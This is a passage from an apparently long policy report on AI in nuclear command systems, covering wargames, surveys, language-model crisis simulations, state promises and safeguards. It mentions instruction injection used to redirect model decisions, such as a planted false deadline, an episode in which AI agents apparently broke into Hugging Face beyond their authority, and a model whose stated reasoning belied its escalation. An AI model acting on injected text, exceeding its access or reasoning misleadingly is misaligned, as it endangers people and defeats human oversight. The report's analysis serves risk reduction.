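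Other arguments against delegation would hold even if the systems were perfectly secure. One is reliability, because software can be wrong even when no one has attacked it. AI Frontiers points out that there is no training data for fighting a nuclear war. Hruby and Miller describe "brittle failure", in which a system breaks down in situations its rules or training did not cover. Better encryption may keep intruders out, but it does not help a model recognise a new kind of attack.

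The argument from accountability would remain even if the system were secure and reliable. General Cotton, in testimony that Shanahan quotes, promised that AI would stay subordinate to "the authority and accountability vested in humans". Accountability matters more before a launch decision than after a nuclear war, when holding someone responsible might mean little. A leader who expects to answer for a decision has a reason to question the warning, whereas a programmer who set a threshold years earlier is in a very different position.

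The most far-reaching objections are moral. Lin thinks wisdom, compassion and mercy have a part in decisions about nuclear weapons, and that people who feel no horror at nuclear war are probably the wrong people to make them. Lowther and McGiffin, by contrast, count AI's ability to weigh alternatives in a "thoroughly unemotional manner" among its strengths. Shanahan says machines cannot replicate human moral judgement, though Lin says it is uncertain whether this will remain true in the long term. The disagreement is partly about what makes a nuclear decision good, which no security test can resolve.

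Unlike the cyber argument, arguments from morality and accountability can support a permanent ban. But the cyber argument may persuade people whom the other arguments do not move. For example, a general who cares only about deterrence has good reason to reject a launch system that an enemy might trigger or disable.

### Is anyone proposing to hand over the decision?

Lin writes that "no serious proposal" has emerged to entrust a computer with the actual decision to launch, and he calls the idea of giving ChatGPT the launch codes a misleading caricature. Lowther and McGiffin's articles challenge this claim. Lin could reply that their proposal was not serious, and they could reply that, under it, the president makes the decision in advance. Still, Lin seems right about what governments say they want.

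AI Frontiers gives a political reason to expect that leaders will not delegate nuclear decisions to AI. Leaders who would not let AI choose a Supreme Court judge are unlikely to give it the most important decision of their lives, and authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. The commentary also cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military, none of which involved AI for nuclear decisions. This is useful evidence, although a secret project might not appear among published requests. Perimeter is a partial counterexample to the political argument, because Soviet leaders were apparently willing to let an unknown duty officer decide, but only after their own deaths.

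In *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, a talk in Washington in September 2026, Shanahan said that giving AI the power to launch may be less dangerous than letting it speed up decisions, shape "what commanders believe to be true" and increasingly act on people's behalf. His concern included AI in conventional command systems and intelligence platforms, which a rule about launch authority would not cover.

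### Whether the argument rules out AI in warning and advice

Chris McGuire, a former White House official, believes AI has to be used throughout NC3, especially in early warning, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with the president. He said in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that "no AI in NC3" was a "profoundly wrong" summary of the policy he had helped to promote.

The argument against delegation supports this line only if the president can check what the AI reports. Lin imagines a command chain in which AI handles everything from the sensor data to a confident recommendation, with no people involved until the national leader receives it. The leader is formally in the loop but has no other information to judge the recommendation by, and automation bias may make it harder to reject. A false input could then cause a launch almost as directly as if the AI had given the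 order.

A complete ban on AI would go too far. AI that predicts which missile parts will fail cannot start a war by producing a false reading. Lin regards AI as less risky where people have time to review its output, can compare that output with the truth, and can carry on without the AI if it fails. Help with planning in peacetime can meet all of these conditions, while a warning that the president has minutes to act on meets few of them.

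Early warning is therefore the hardest case. Hruby and Miller think AI could improve it by combining data faster and distinguishing missiles from other objects, and they expect this use of AI to be stabilising with today's sensors if operators manage the risks. They also warn that people may not be able to notice an error, or to reach an independent result in the time available. Some officers would reduce the human role further. In 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should supervise nuclear missile detection rather than approve each step, because machines are faster.

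Faster warning helps only if leaders use the time it saves to check the report against a source that the same attacker could not have altered. If they use that time to launch sooner, using AI for warning comes close to the delegation that governments say they reject. Changing the weapons could provide much more time. Lin points out that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning, although he takes no position on whether to remove them. Its leaders could wait to learn whether the attack was real, regardless of which software had reported it.

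## What wargames and survey experiments show about people and AI

The case against delegation depends on people ordering fewer wrongful nuclear launches than AI would. Nobody can test this on real leaders in a real crisis, so researchers have put officials and experts into wargames, asked politicians and the public about imaginary threats, and had language models play the leaders of nuclear states. Some of this work also helps answer whether fear of hacking would make leaders more willing to hand the launch decision to a machine, a question that people making the cyber argument tend to overlook.

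### A wargame about hacking nuclear command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports the results of one wargame, repeated with 580 players in 115 teams. Sessions took place over about two years, online, at US institutions such as the Naval War College, Stanford University and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway, Argentina and Thailand. More than half of the players were senior professionals with at least 15 years' experience. About 16% said they had nuclear expertise, and 15% said they were cyber experts.

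Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state. In the first crisis, a neighbour of equal strength had stirred up a revolt in a border region, claimed the region as its own and hinted at using nuclear weapons to keep it. In the second, more dangerous crisis, the neighbour invaded, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote one response plan for each crisis, choosing from 16 kinds of action. No opponent replied to their moves, so every team faced the same situation.

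The designers randomly assigned each team one of four versions of the game, which differed only in what teams learned about cyber attacks on NC3. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the rival from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Others learned that the rival had such a weapon against them, and that it was unclear how to fix the weakness it exploited. A third group had both the weapon and the weakness, and a fourth had neither.

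| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first crisis | Used the cyber weapon, second crisis | Launched a nuclear attack, second crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Weapon and weakness | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Weakness only | 28% | Had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | Had none | 0% |

No team launched a nuclear attack in the first crisis. In the second, 9% of all teams did, and every team that did had the cyber weapon. If the four groups were about the same size, 21% was roughly six teams and 11% roughly three, so the difference between them could easily be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain why none of the 55 or so teams without the weapon launched a nuclear attack.

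Overconfidence seems to explain much of the weapon's effect. The designers described the weapon and the weakness in almost the same uncertain terms, but players tended to trust the weapon and play down the weakness. In the second crisis, just over 30% of the teams without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyber attack on NC3 was less escalatory than other options, often because it was covert. But of the 43 teams that described a plan to disable the rival's nuclear forces, 39 included a cyber attack on NC3, and 19 of these combined it with other means, including open attacks such as air strikes.

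A real weapon would be much less dependable. Schneider and colleagues deliberately described a worst case, and they consider such a weapon unlikely unless the target has a highly centralised network with very few backups. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* similarly argues that highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Networks with fewer central hubs and more alternative routes would make a rival less sure of success, which Schneider and colleagues think might deter an attack. AI that finds intruders could add to this doubt if the rival has some reason to believe it works.

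### Automating launch to escape the hackers

In the wargame, fear of losing the command network did not lead to early launches. No team with only the weakness used nuclear weapons. On those teams, 60% of players in the first crisis and 48% in the second thought the weakness had led to more nuclear restraint.

Some of this restraint came from doubt about whether the weapons would work. One player wrote that the team did not use them because it "thought NC3 might be compromised". It is hard to take comfort in this kind of restraint, because a government unsure it can retaliate has a strong reason to fix the problem.

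Many teams tried to fix the problem by giving up control of their nuclear forces. One planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another wanted to protect its NC3 by "disabling to bring to an autonomous level", which seems to mean cutting off the network and letting the forces act alone. A third intended to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. Some of these teams also hoped announcing their plans would deter the rival from using its cyber weapon.

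Some people in the game treated the vulnerability of their existing command network as a reason to delegate, which complicates the argument that AI's vulnerability to attack is a reason not to. Delegation would not have removed the danger, because an attacker could still feed false sensor data to an automated launcher. Isolating the launcher from the network would make it harder to hack, but also harder for the leaders to stop.

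Some of the plans would also have made intrusion detection part of the launch decision. One team gave lower-level commanders authority to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its NC3. Under such orders, a nuclear launch could result from a false positive in the software that defends the network, or from an ordinary fault such as the one that cut crews in Wyoming off from their missiles in 2010.

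It is hard to tell how common this reaction would be. Schneider and colleagues report that "many" teams delegated or automated launch, but they give no number and mostly discuss the two together. Delegating launch authority to an officer is a much smaller step than automating launch, because the officer can still doubt the evidence. The study also did not have players consider how an AI launch system might fail. If it had, more of them might have rejected such a system.

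Still, the result gives an extra reason to defend NC3 well. A government that trusts its network has less need to automate retaliation, so AI that protects the network could make it easier to keep AI out of the launch decision. Confidence in the defence seems dangerous mainly when combined with a weapon that appears able to disarm the rival. The teams most prone to nuclear use had such a weapon and had been told that their own NC3 had no weakness, while equally secure teams without the weapon never used nuclear weapons.

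These players are better substitutes for leaders than most experimental subjects. Many had long careers in government, the military or industry, and they debated their decisions for about three hours rather than answering a survey alone. But they made only one move in each crisis, nobody responded to it, and no lives were at stake. Their teams also had to agree. One player who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported that colleagues had "overruled and impeached" their head of government. An American president can order a launch without anybody's agreement, so the game may include a check that a real president would not face.

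### How people react to an automated threat

A government might also automate launch to frighten its rivals. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether this would work by asking British people to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. All respondents first read a version in which Vladimir Putin warns NATO, without mentioning nuclear weapons, not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read one in which he threatens to respond at once with at least one nuclear weapon against Britain or other European countries.

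In one version of this explicit threat, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, Russian AI will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is real.

Schwartz and Horowitz put these scenarios to 800 members of the British public in September 2023 and to about 1,060 more in February 2024. For the second group, they removed a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because its strong wording might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024, they repeated the survey with the softer wording among 117 members of parliament (MPs), who read both forms of the explicit threat in random order.

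Explicit threats were more effective than a vague warning, even without automation. In the first survey, 35% of respondents thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, while 56% thought so when the threats were explicit. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. The table shows how the results changed when AI controlled the launch instead of Putin.

| Respondents | Expected chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying the threat | Expected chance of accidental nuclear use |
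|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No clear difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No clear difference | About 9 points lower | No clear difference |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at just under 40% whether or not a machine made the decision, but they were less willing to defy the threat when a machine did. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody can bargain with, and that they may also have found it easier to justify backing down from an unprecedented threat.

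The effect may also be partly due to chance. The difference in the MPs' willingness to defy the threat was only 0.18 points on the original seven-point scale. If automation made no difference, a result that strong would appear by chance about one time in 25, and the researchers compared three outcomes, which made a chance finding more likely. The evidence that automation makes threats more effective is therefore suggestive for politicians. It is mixed for the public, because the second survey found no clear effect on willingness to defy the threat.

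In the surveys, explicit threats also had drawbacks for the country making them. They made the public see Russia as more dangerous, increased support for higher defence spending and reduced support for nuclear disarmament. Automation did not clearly add to these effects, possibly because most people already felt threatened. A government that had already decided to make an explicit threat might therefore see little diplomatic harm in automating it.

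None of the scenarios mentioned hacking, which might change the result in either direction. Members of the public expected more accidents from an automated system, and Schwartz and Horowitz note that fear of an accident may encourage the target to back down. A launch system known to be easy to hack might frighten the target even more, because nobody could be sure of controlling it. It would also be more dangerous for its owner, because a third party could hack it and start a war.

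MPs are closer to power than ordinary voters, and the 117 surveyed are a substantial share of the 650 in the House of Commons. But most MPs would not take part in such a decision, and answering a questionnaire is very different from choosing whether to risk a British city. The surveys are also about people who receive a threat, so they provide no direct evidence on whether leaders in Russia or elsewhere would accept the risk of automating their own weapons.

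### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Keeping a person in charge of the decision helps only if that person is willing to reject bad advice. People may trust a machine even when it is wrong, which is called automation bias, or distrust it even when it is right, which is called algorithm aversion. In a warning centre, an officer could therefore report a false alarm as an attack or dismiss a warning of a real one.

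In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how these errors vary with people's knowledge of AI. They gave a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task set in a national security context. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

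The pattern is worrying because national leaders are rarely technical experts. A president who has had a few briefings on AI and used it for office work may be close to the point where overconfidence is most likely. A short course before taking office might make things worse if it taught leaders what the system can do but not how it fails. This is an extrapolation from the general public, and a president would also have advisers who know more.

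Newer evidence from the military is more encouraging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public, and describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The military group's trust in AI matched AI's reliability more closely, and the group was less prone to automation bias. The paper attributes this to training in decision-making and in AI, although people who choose a military academy may also differ from the public in other ways.

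The same study found that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion. Exercises that teach officers to catch false warnings may therefore also need to include genuine warnings that look suspicious.

Senior commanders can also override good individual judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* notes that some of the risk from military AI comes from their decisions about how to use it, rather than from an individual operator's bias. If the procedure allows thirty seconds to confirm a warning, even a well-trained officer has little chance to question it, so the person who set that limit, more than the officer, has delegated the decision to AI.

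Neither experiment shows how often leaders would catch a false warning of nuclear attack. Participants in such experiments know that a wrong answer will do no serious harm, and they do not face an attacker who has tailored the deception to them. Fear might make a leader more careful, or more willing to accept whatever the screen shows. The findings are a reasonable guide to which kinds of training might help the officers who operate the systems, but a much weaker guide to what a president would do when warned of an attack.

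### Language models as nuclear leaders

The wargames and surveys examine how people behave around machines. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) instead had language models play both sides of a nuclear crisis. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

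On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither could see the other's choice until both had moved. They chose from 30 actions ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of these actions, but Payne gave each one a score and used the scores to define four thresholds:

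- nuclear signalling (125 or more), which covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, with no weapon employed;
- tactical use (450 or more), which means actually employing tactical nuclear weapons, the kind intended for the battlefield;
- strategic threat (850 or more), a threat to carry out strategic nuclear strikes;
- strategic war (1,000), a full strategic nuclear exchange.

The table shows how often each model crossed each threshold. Each model appeared 14 times, counting both sides of its game against itself, so 7% is one appearance.

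| Model | Signalling | Tactical use | Strategic threat | Strategic war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of the games, and at least one side crossed the threshold for tactical use in the same share, so the two results are easy to confuse. The second figure may overstate how often a weapon was detonated, because it seems to count every action that scored 450 or more, which would include threats higher up the scale. In one game, Claude's stated reasoning described a strategic threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

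All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, on the fourth turn of a game about fear of a first strike. The other two cases were GPT-5.2's, and both came from a feature that imitates accidents. With a probability of 5% to 15%, the program replaced a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, and only the side responsible was told that this was unintended. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wide campaign of nuclear strikes in the other. A system that usually stops just short of the worst outcome is therefore still dangerous if a fault or an attacker can make its actions slightly more severe.

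### What the models' behaviour implies for delegation

GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in only 17% of its appearances in games without a deadline, but in every appearance in games with one. In one game it mostly avoided escalation for 18 turns. On turn 19, shortly before the deadline, it chose the campaign of nuclear strikes, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets". The accident feature turned this into all-out war. Its rival, Gemini, had predicted a conventional response because GPT-5.2 had so often done less than it threatened.

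This is the most useful finding for anyone who might certify an AI system for nuclear decisions. Testers who ran only the games without deadlines would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious, perhaps too cautious. Payne suggests that safety training gave the model a high threshold for escalation, which the prospect of certain defeat could overcome, but he could not confirm this from outside OpenAI. The games with deadlines also used different crisis scenarios, which may explain part of the change.

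If the description of a crisis can change a model's choice this much, an attacker might not need to forge a missile warning. Adding a false deadline to the reports the model reads, or making its side's position look hopeless, might be enough. Payne did not test this, but the experiments on instruction injection show that an attacker's text can redirect a language model's decisions.

A model's explanations would give a supervisor limited protection. In one game, Claude wrote in its assessment that it might be giving too little weight to the risk of escalation, then escalated dramatically on the same turn. A supervisor who read only the assessment might have thought it thoughtful and been reassured.

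None of the models chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession, which ranged from a minimal gesture to surrender. The mildest action they took was returning to the starting position, which made up about 7% of choices. Nuclear threats did not often make the other side retreat. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions.

The rules of the game probably account for some of this aggression. The side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough gain won the game outright. Nuclear combat damaged both sides' forces, but the game did not simulate civilians dying, fleeing or voting. The models also received descriptions of the leaders they played. One leader was dramatic, ambitious and tolerant of risk, so a model that played the part well would be expected to take risks.

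No people played Payne's game, so the results do not show that AI would use nuclear weapons more readily than a human leader. In the second crisis of the earlier wargame, 9% of human teams launched a nuclear attack, but this is a poor comparison because those teams made one move with no opponent and could not win by escalating. Payne cites a closer comparison from 2024, in which Max Lamparth and colleagues gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Those models are now several generations old, and newer versions have also replaced the ones in Payne's tournament.

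The models are the weakest substitutes for leaders, because Payne himself treats their resemblance to human judgement as unproven. They are only somewhat better substitutes for a future AI with launch authority. A government that built such a system would probably train and restrict it for that task rather than use a general chatbot told to win. Lowther and McGiffin, for example, proposed limiting theirs to responses a president had already chosen. The games can still disprove a claim of safety, because one well-documented case of a cautious model turning aggressive is enough to show that calm behaviour in one set of tests does not guarantee it in another.

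The games also leave out the arrangement governments are most likely to adopt, in which AI advises a person who makes the decision. European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues that understanding how AI influences real people making hard decisions should be a top priority, and calls for more experimental wargames to study it. The most useful wargame for the cyber argument would give every team an AI adviser, secretly corrupt the advice to some teams, and count how many of them notice before they choose. Giving half of those teams a separate source of information would also test whether an independent check protects people as well as we would expect from the arithmetic.

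## What states have promised and which safeguards are proposed

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but most were thinking of the order to launch. Two or three words in a promise can determine whether it also covers software that warns of an attack, advises a leader or defends a network.

### The wording of the promises

Lin's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* reproduces promises that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022. The United States promised to keep a human in the loop for decisions to "initiate and terminate nuclear weapon employment", which covers ending a nuclear war as well as starting one. Britain promised "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, regardless of how it uses AI. In a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, all three governments promised "human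 control and involvement" in every action critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

Britain's own promise is the narrowest of these, because a prime minister could keep political control of the weapons while AI prepared all the information he or she had about an attack. The joint paper goes further by including the word "informing", but "involvement" is vague, because a government could say an officer was involved even if he or she merely watched the software.

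In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese account that Lin quotes adds the words "instead of AI". This was an important step because it included China, but the leaders mentioned only the decision to use the weapons.

The following month, Congress passed the US defence authorisation act for 2025. Section 1638 states Congress's view that AI should not weaken nuclear safeguards, including the checks that a message from the command authorities is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The mention of message checks is relevant to network defence because a badly designed defence agent could interfere with them. But Congress wrote "should" and attached no penalty. A stricter 2023 bill, which did not pass, would have banned federal spending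 on a nuclear launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control. In March 2026, Senator Elissa Slotkin proposed a direct ban on using AI to launch nuclear weapons.

A 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of integrating AI into NC3 called on nuclear-armed states to keep these systems under human control. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text in November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the full Assembly adopted it in December. The United States and Russia, which own most of the world's nuclear weapons, both voted against it. Their votes do not mean that they want machines to make nuclear decisions, since the United States had already promised to leave those decisions to humans.

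The table gives a plain reading of how far each text extends beyond the launch decision.

| Text | Force | AI for warning and advice | AI for cyber defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy, 2022 | One government's policy | Covered where critical to informing the president | Covered where it affects critical warning data or orders |
| British policy, 2022 | One government's policy | Not clearly covered | Not covered |
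| US, British and French paper, 2022 | Political promise by three governments | Covered where critical to informing a decision | Covered where it affects critical warning data or orders |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Political statement by two leaders | Not covered | Not covered |
| Section 1638, 2024 | US law without a penalty | Not clearly covered | Covered where it affects the checking of orders |
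| UN resolution, 2025 | Recommendation to nuclear-armed states | Covered as part of NC3 | Probably covered as part of NC3 |

None of these commitments is a treaty, so a government could abandon one without breaking international law. Officials could also dispute several entries in the table. Lin writes that it is unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early-warning information. It is even less clear whether it includes a program that isolates a server in the warning network.

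Lin would prefer governments to promise "meaningful human control" or "appropriate levels of human judgment". He argues that even without agreed definitions, these phrases make officials think about what the person is supposed to do. For network defence, an operational rule would be more useful. For example, a military command could require human approval before software isolates any machine that carries warning data or orders, and let the software act on its own elsewhere.

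### Russia and the other nuclear-armed states

Russia does not appear to have made a comparable promise about AI. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, reserves the decision on nuclear use for the president. That does not settle what machines may do before and after the decision, and the present role of Perimeter is unknown.

In November 2026 President Putin joined Trump and Xi in a declaration at a summit in Shenzhen. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it. Putin said that nobody would be forced to comply. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, lists its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the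 evils of nuclear war. The list does not include AI, though the promised dialogue would be a natural place to raise it.

India's doctrine requires civilian political leaders to authorise nuclear retaliation, and Pakistan gives such decisions to its National Command Authority. Like Russia's rules, these identify who decides but do not cover the software that informs the decision-makers. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it has no public policy on the question.

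North Korea's position is the most worrying. A law it adopted in 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if a hostile attack endangers its nuclear command system. This may refer to standing orders for officers rather than a machine that launches by itself. Either way, a cyber attack on the command system could be grounds for a nuclear strike. Some teams in Schneider and colleagues' wargame wrote similar plans, which make a false alarm in network defence far more dangerous.

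### The US–China dialogue

Trump and Xi met at the White House in September 2026. Their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence", and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese account of the summit, quoted in an article in War on the Rocks (2026), included the statement that "AI must be kept under human control". According to the same article, the arrangements had no means of enforcement or verification.

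On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also met separately, so the exchange due by November may have consisted only of the leaders' talks.

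Bessent gave the fullest account of what Trump and Xi agreed in a television interview the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Trump separately announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them.

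If Bessent's account is right, this agreement is much broader than the one from 2024, because it covers conventional weapons too. It is also less certain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how it will work.

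States could disagree about what counts as "major". If one state disabled a server in a rival's warning network, the rival would probably consider it a major military action, but an official on the other side might call it routine defence. The first half of Bessent's account is too broad if taken literally. Requiring human involvement in every military decision that AI makes would rule out a program that automatically blocks one suspicious connection on an army's own network, which the two governments can hardly have meant.

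The incident channel also lacks important details. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the channel might be used when an AI agent gains unauthorised access to computers in either country. Both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents, then agree on when to tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. An agent that quietly entered a command network without damaging anything might fall below that threshold, although it could be far more dangerous.

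Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, thinks both countries' leaders should quickly learn of an incident that affects nuclear command. But a government may not know at first that its own agent caused the incident. OpenAI took about a week after the break-in at Hugging Face to find out that its own agents were responsible. If a military agent strayed into a rival's network and its operators took that long to find out, the rival might have to interpret the intrusion without an explanation. A call would also be awkward for both sides, because it could reveal what one country's agent can do or how the other detected it.

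### Red lines and a hotline

Shortly before the September summit, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai published more specific proposals, both described in The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyber attack on the other country's NC3 or its strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack might be unable to tell whether the other government had ordered the attack.

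Jiang proposes two explicit red lines: AI must not decide by itself to use nuclear weapons, and it must not attack nuclear command systems autonomously. He would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants the two countries to define "meaningful human control" together, so that they cannot use the same phrase to justify very different degrees of autonomy. Finally, he proposes a military hotline that would let one government tell the other that an AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The hotline is meant for cases where a rival mistakes an automatic defensive response for an attack.

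Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when The Straits Times reported on them. Bessent later said the Shenzhen agreement requires a human to start major operations, as Sisson's rule does, but he did not mention cyber attacks on NC3.

Sisson's rule would address the danger of an external response that no official approved. It would still let a person order a cyber attack on NC3, as most teams with the cyber weapon did in Schneider and colleagues' wargame. A complete ban on cyber operations against NC3 would also cover such attacks, but governments would have to give up much more.

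Both proposals also depend on recognising a nuclear command system. Entanglement makes this difficult, and the rival will not publish a list of such machines. A simpler rule would bar AI from acting on another state's military networks without a person's approval. This would be easier to build into an agent, because the agent would not have to judge what each server is for.

China may well not answer a hotline. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. She writes that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to Washington until the leadership has settled its response, which may take days. A warning of missile attack leaves only minutes to respond. The hotline might work better for an intrusion discovered in peacetime, when a reply the next day could still prevent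 a bad decision.

### Can anyone check the promises?

Lin thinks states are very unlikely to reach acceptable agreements to limit AI in nuclear systems, because they could not verify compliance. During the Cold War, satellites could photograph missile silos and submarines under construction, but AI development happens indoors and is mostly for civilian purposes. Inspectors would not help much, he argues, because they would have to see the code that was running, and a determined cheat could disguise its purpose. Each country would also have to give up capabilities it might find useful without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

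Inspecting defence agents could do harm even if the inspection worked, because a country that showed its rival the code would give that rival a copy to practise attacking. A country would therefore have a legitimate reason to refuse inspection, so a refusal would not prove cheating.

This is a strong argument against relying on any promise that a state would gain by breaking. A secret way into a rival's NC3 might be very valuable in a war, so each side would suspect the other of keeping one. But a state would have reason to keep a promise not to let AI order a launch, whatever other countries did, because a launch system that attackers could trigger is dangerous first of all to its owner. Some governments might still see an advantage in automatic retaliation, but they would have to announce it to deter anyone, and the announcement would show that they were not keeping the promise.

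The reply to Lin in War on the Rocks argues that unverified arrangements have been useful before. It compares the US–China agreements with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps rivals take to make misunderstandings less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and Washington used it during the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1972 the two countries signed an agreement to reduce the risk of crises at sea. They later created centres for reducing nuclear risks, whose work has included cyber crises since 2013. President Obama used this kind of link in October 2016 to warn Putin about interference in the American election.

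These examples show that rivals will use such a link, though it is hard to know what would have happened without it. The article accepts that states can easily abandon confidence-building measures. In 2023, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia said it would stop sharing the information about its forces that one such agreement required. But the article also argues that a state's departure from an agreed pattern of behaviour can itself be an early warning.

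Lin's objection and this reply are compatible. A government should not protect its own network less because a rival has promised not to attack it, but it can still use the promise to interpret an incident. If both sides have said that no AI may enter the other's NC3 by itself, a government that finds a foreign agent there can ask whether the agent did so. If the intrusion was accidental, the agent's owner has a reason to admit the mistake quickly. A dishonest owner could also claim it was a mistake, so the explanation would have to fit what the defenders found.

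### Independent fail-safe reviews

A government can reduce the risks from its own AI without anyone else's agreement. Isabelle Williams argues for one way to do this, the fail-safe review, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026). Such a review is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check on whether a country's nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States held an early one at the end of the Cold War under Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, and Congress ordered another in 2021.

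Like Lin, Williams argues that keeping a human in the loop is not enough, because AI is already entering intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support. She adds that the people who build the most advanced models generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand the models.

Williams thinks reviewers may no longer be able to assume, as they could in the past, that systems behave largely as their designers intended and that testers can validate them adequately. Reviewers of an AI defender would therefore need to do more than read its specifications. They could list every machine it can reach, including conventional ones that carry nuclear warning data, and identify which links it could cut. They could also have a red team try to make it isolate a healthy relay, and check that a duty officer can switch the defender off.

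Secrecy is less of an obstacle to a domestic review than to an international agreement, because reviewers with clearances can see the code without showing it to a rival. But the public would probably see little of the result, and other countries would have to take the government's word that it had fixed the problems. GAO's audits also show that agencies can be slow to act on known weaknesses. A review would achieve more if a body outside the nuclear command, such as a congressional committee, could follow up each recommendation.

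### Lin's marks applied to cyber defence

To decide which uses of AI deserve the most attention, reviewers could use Lin's six signs of a lower-risk use: mistakes have minor consequences, companies already use something similar, people have time to review the output, they can test it against a clear right answer, the rest of the system works without the AI, and the worst results of a failure can be limited. Lin doesn't combine these into a score, because they concern different things. The more of them a use meets, the more likely it is to be sensible.

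Lin does not apply the marks to network defence, but they separate three possible uses fairly well.

| Lin's mark | AI that flags intrusions | AI that isolates machines | AI that acts on a foreign network |
|---|---|---|---|
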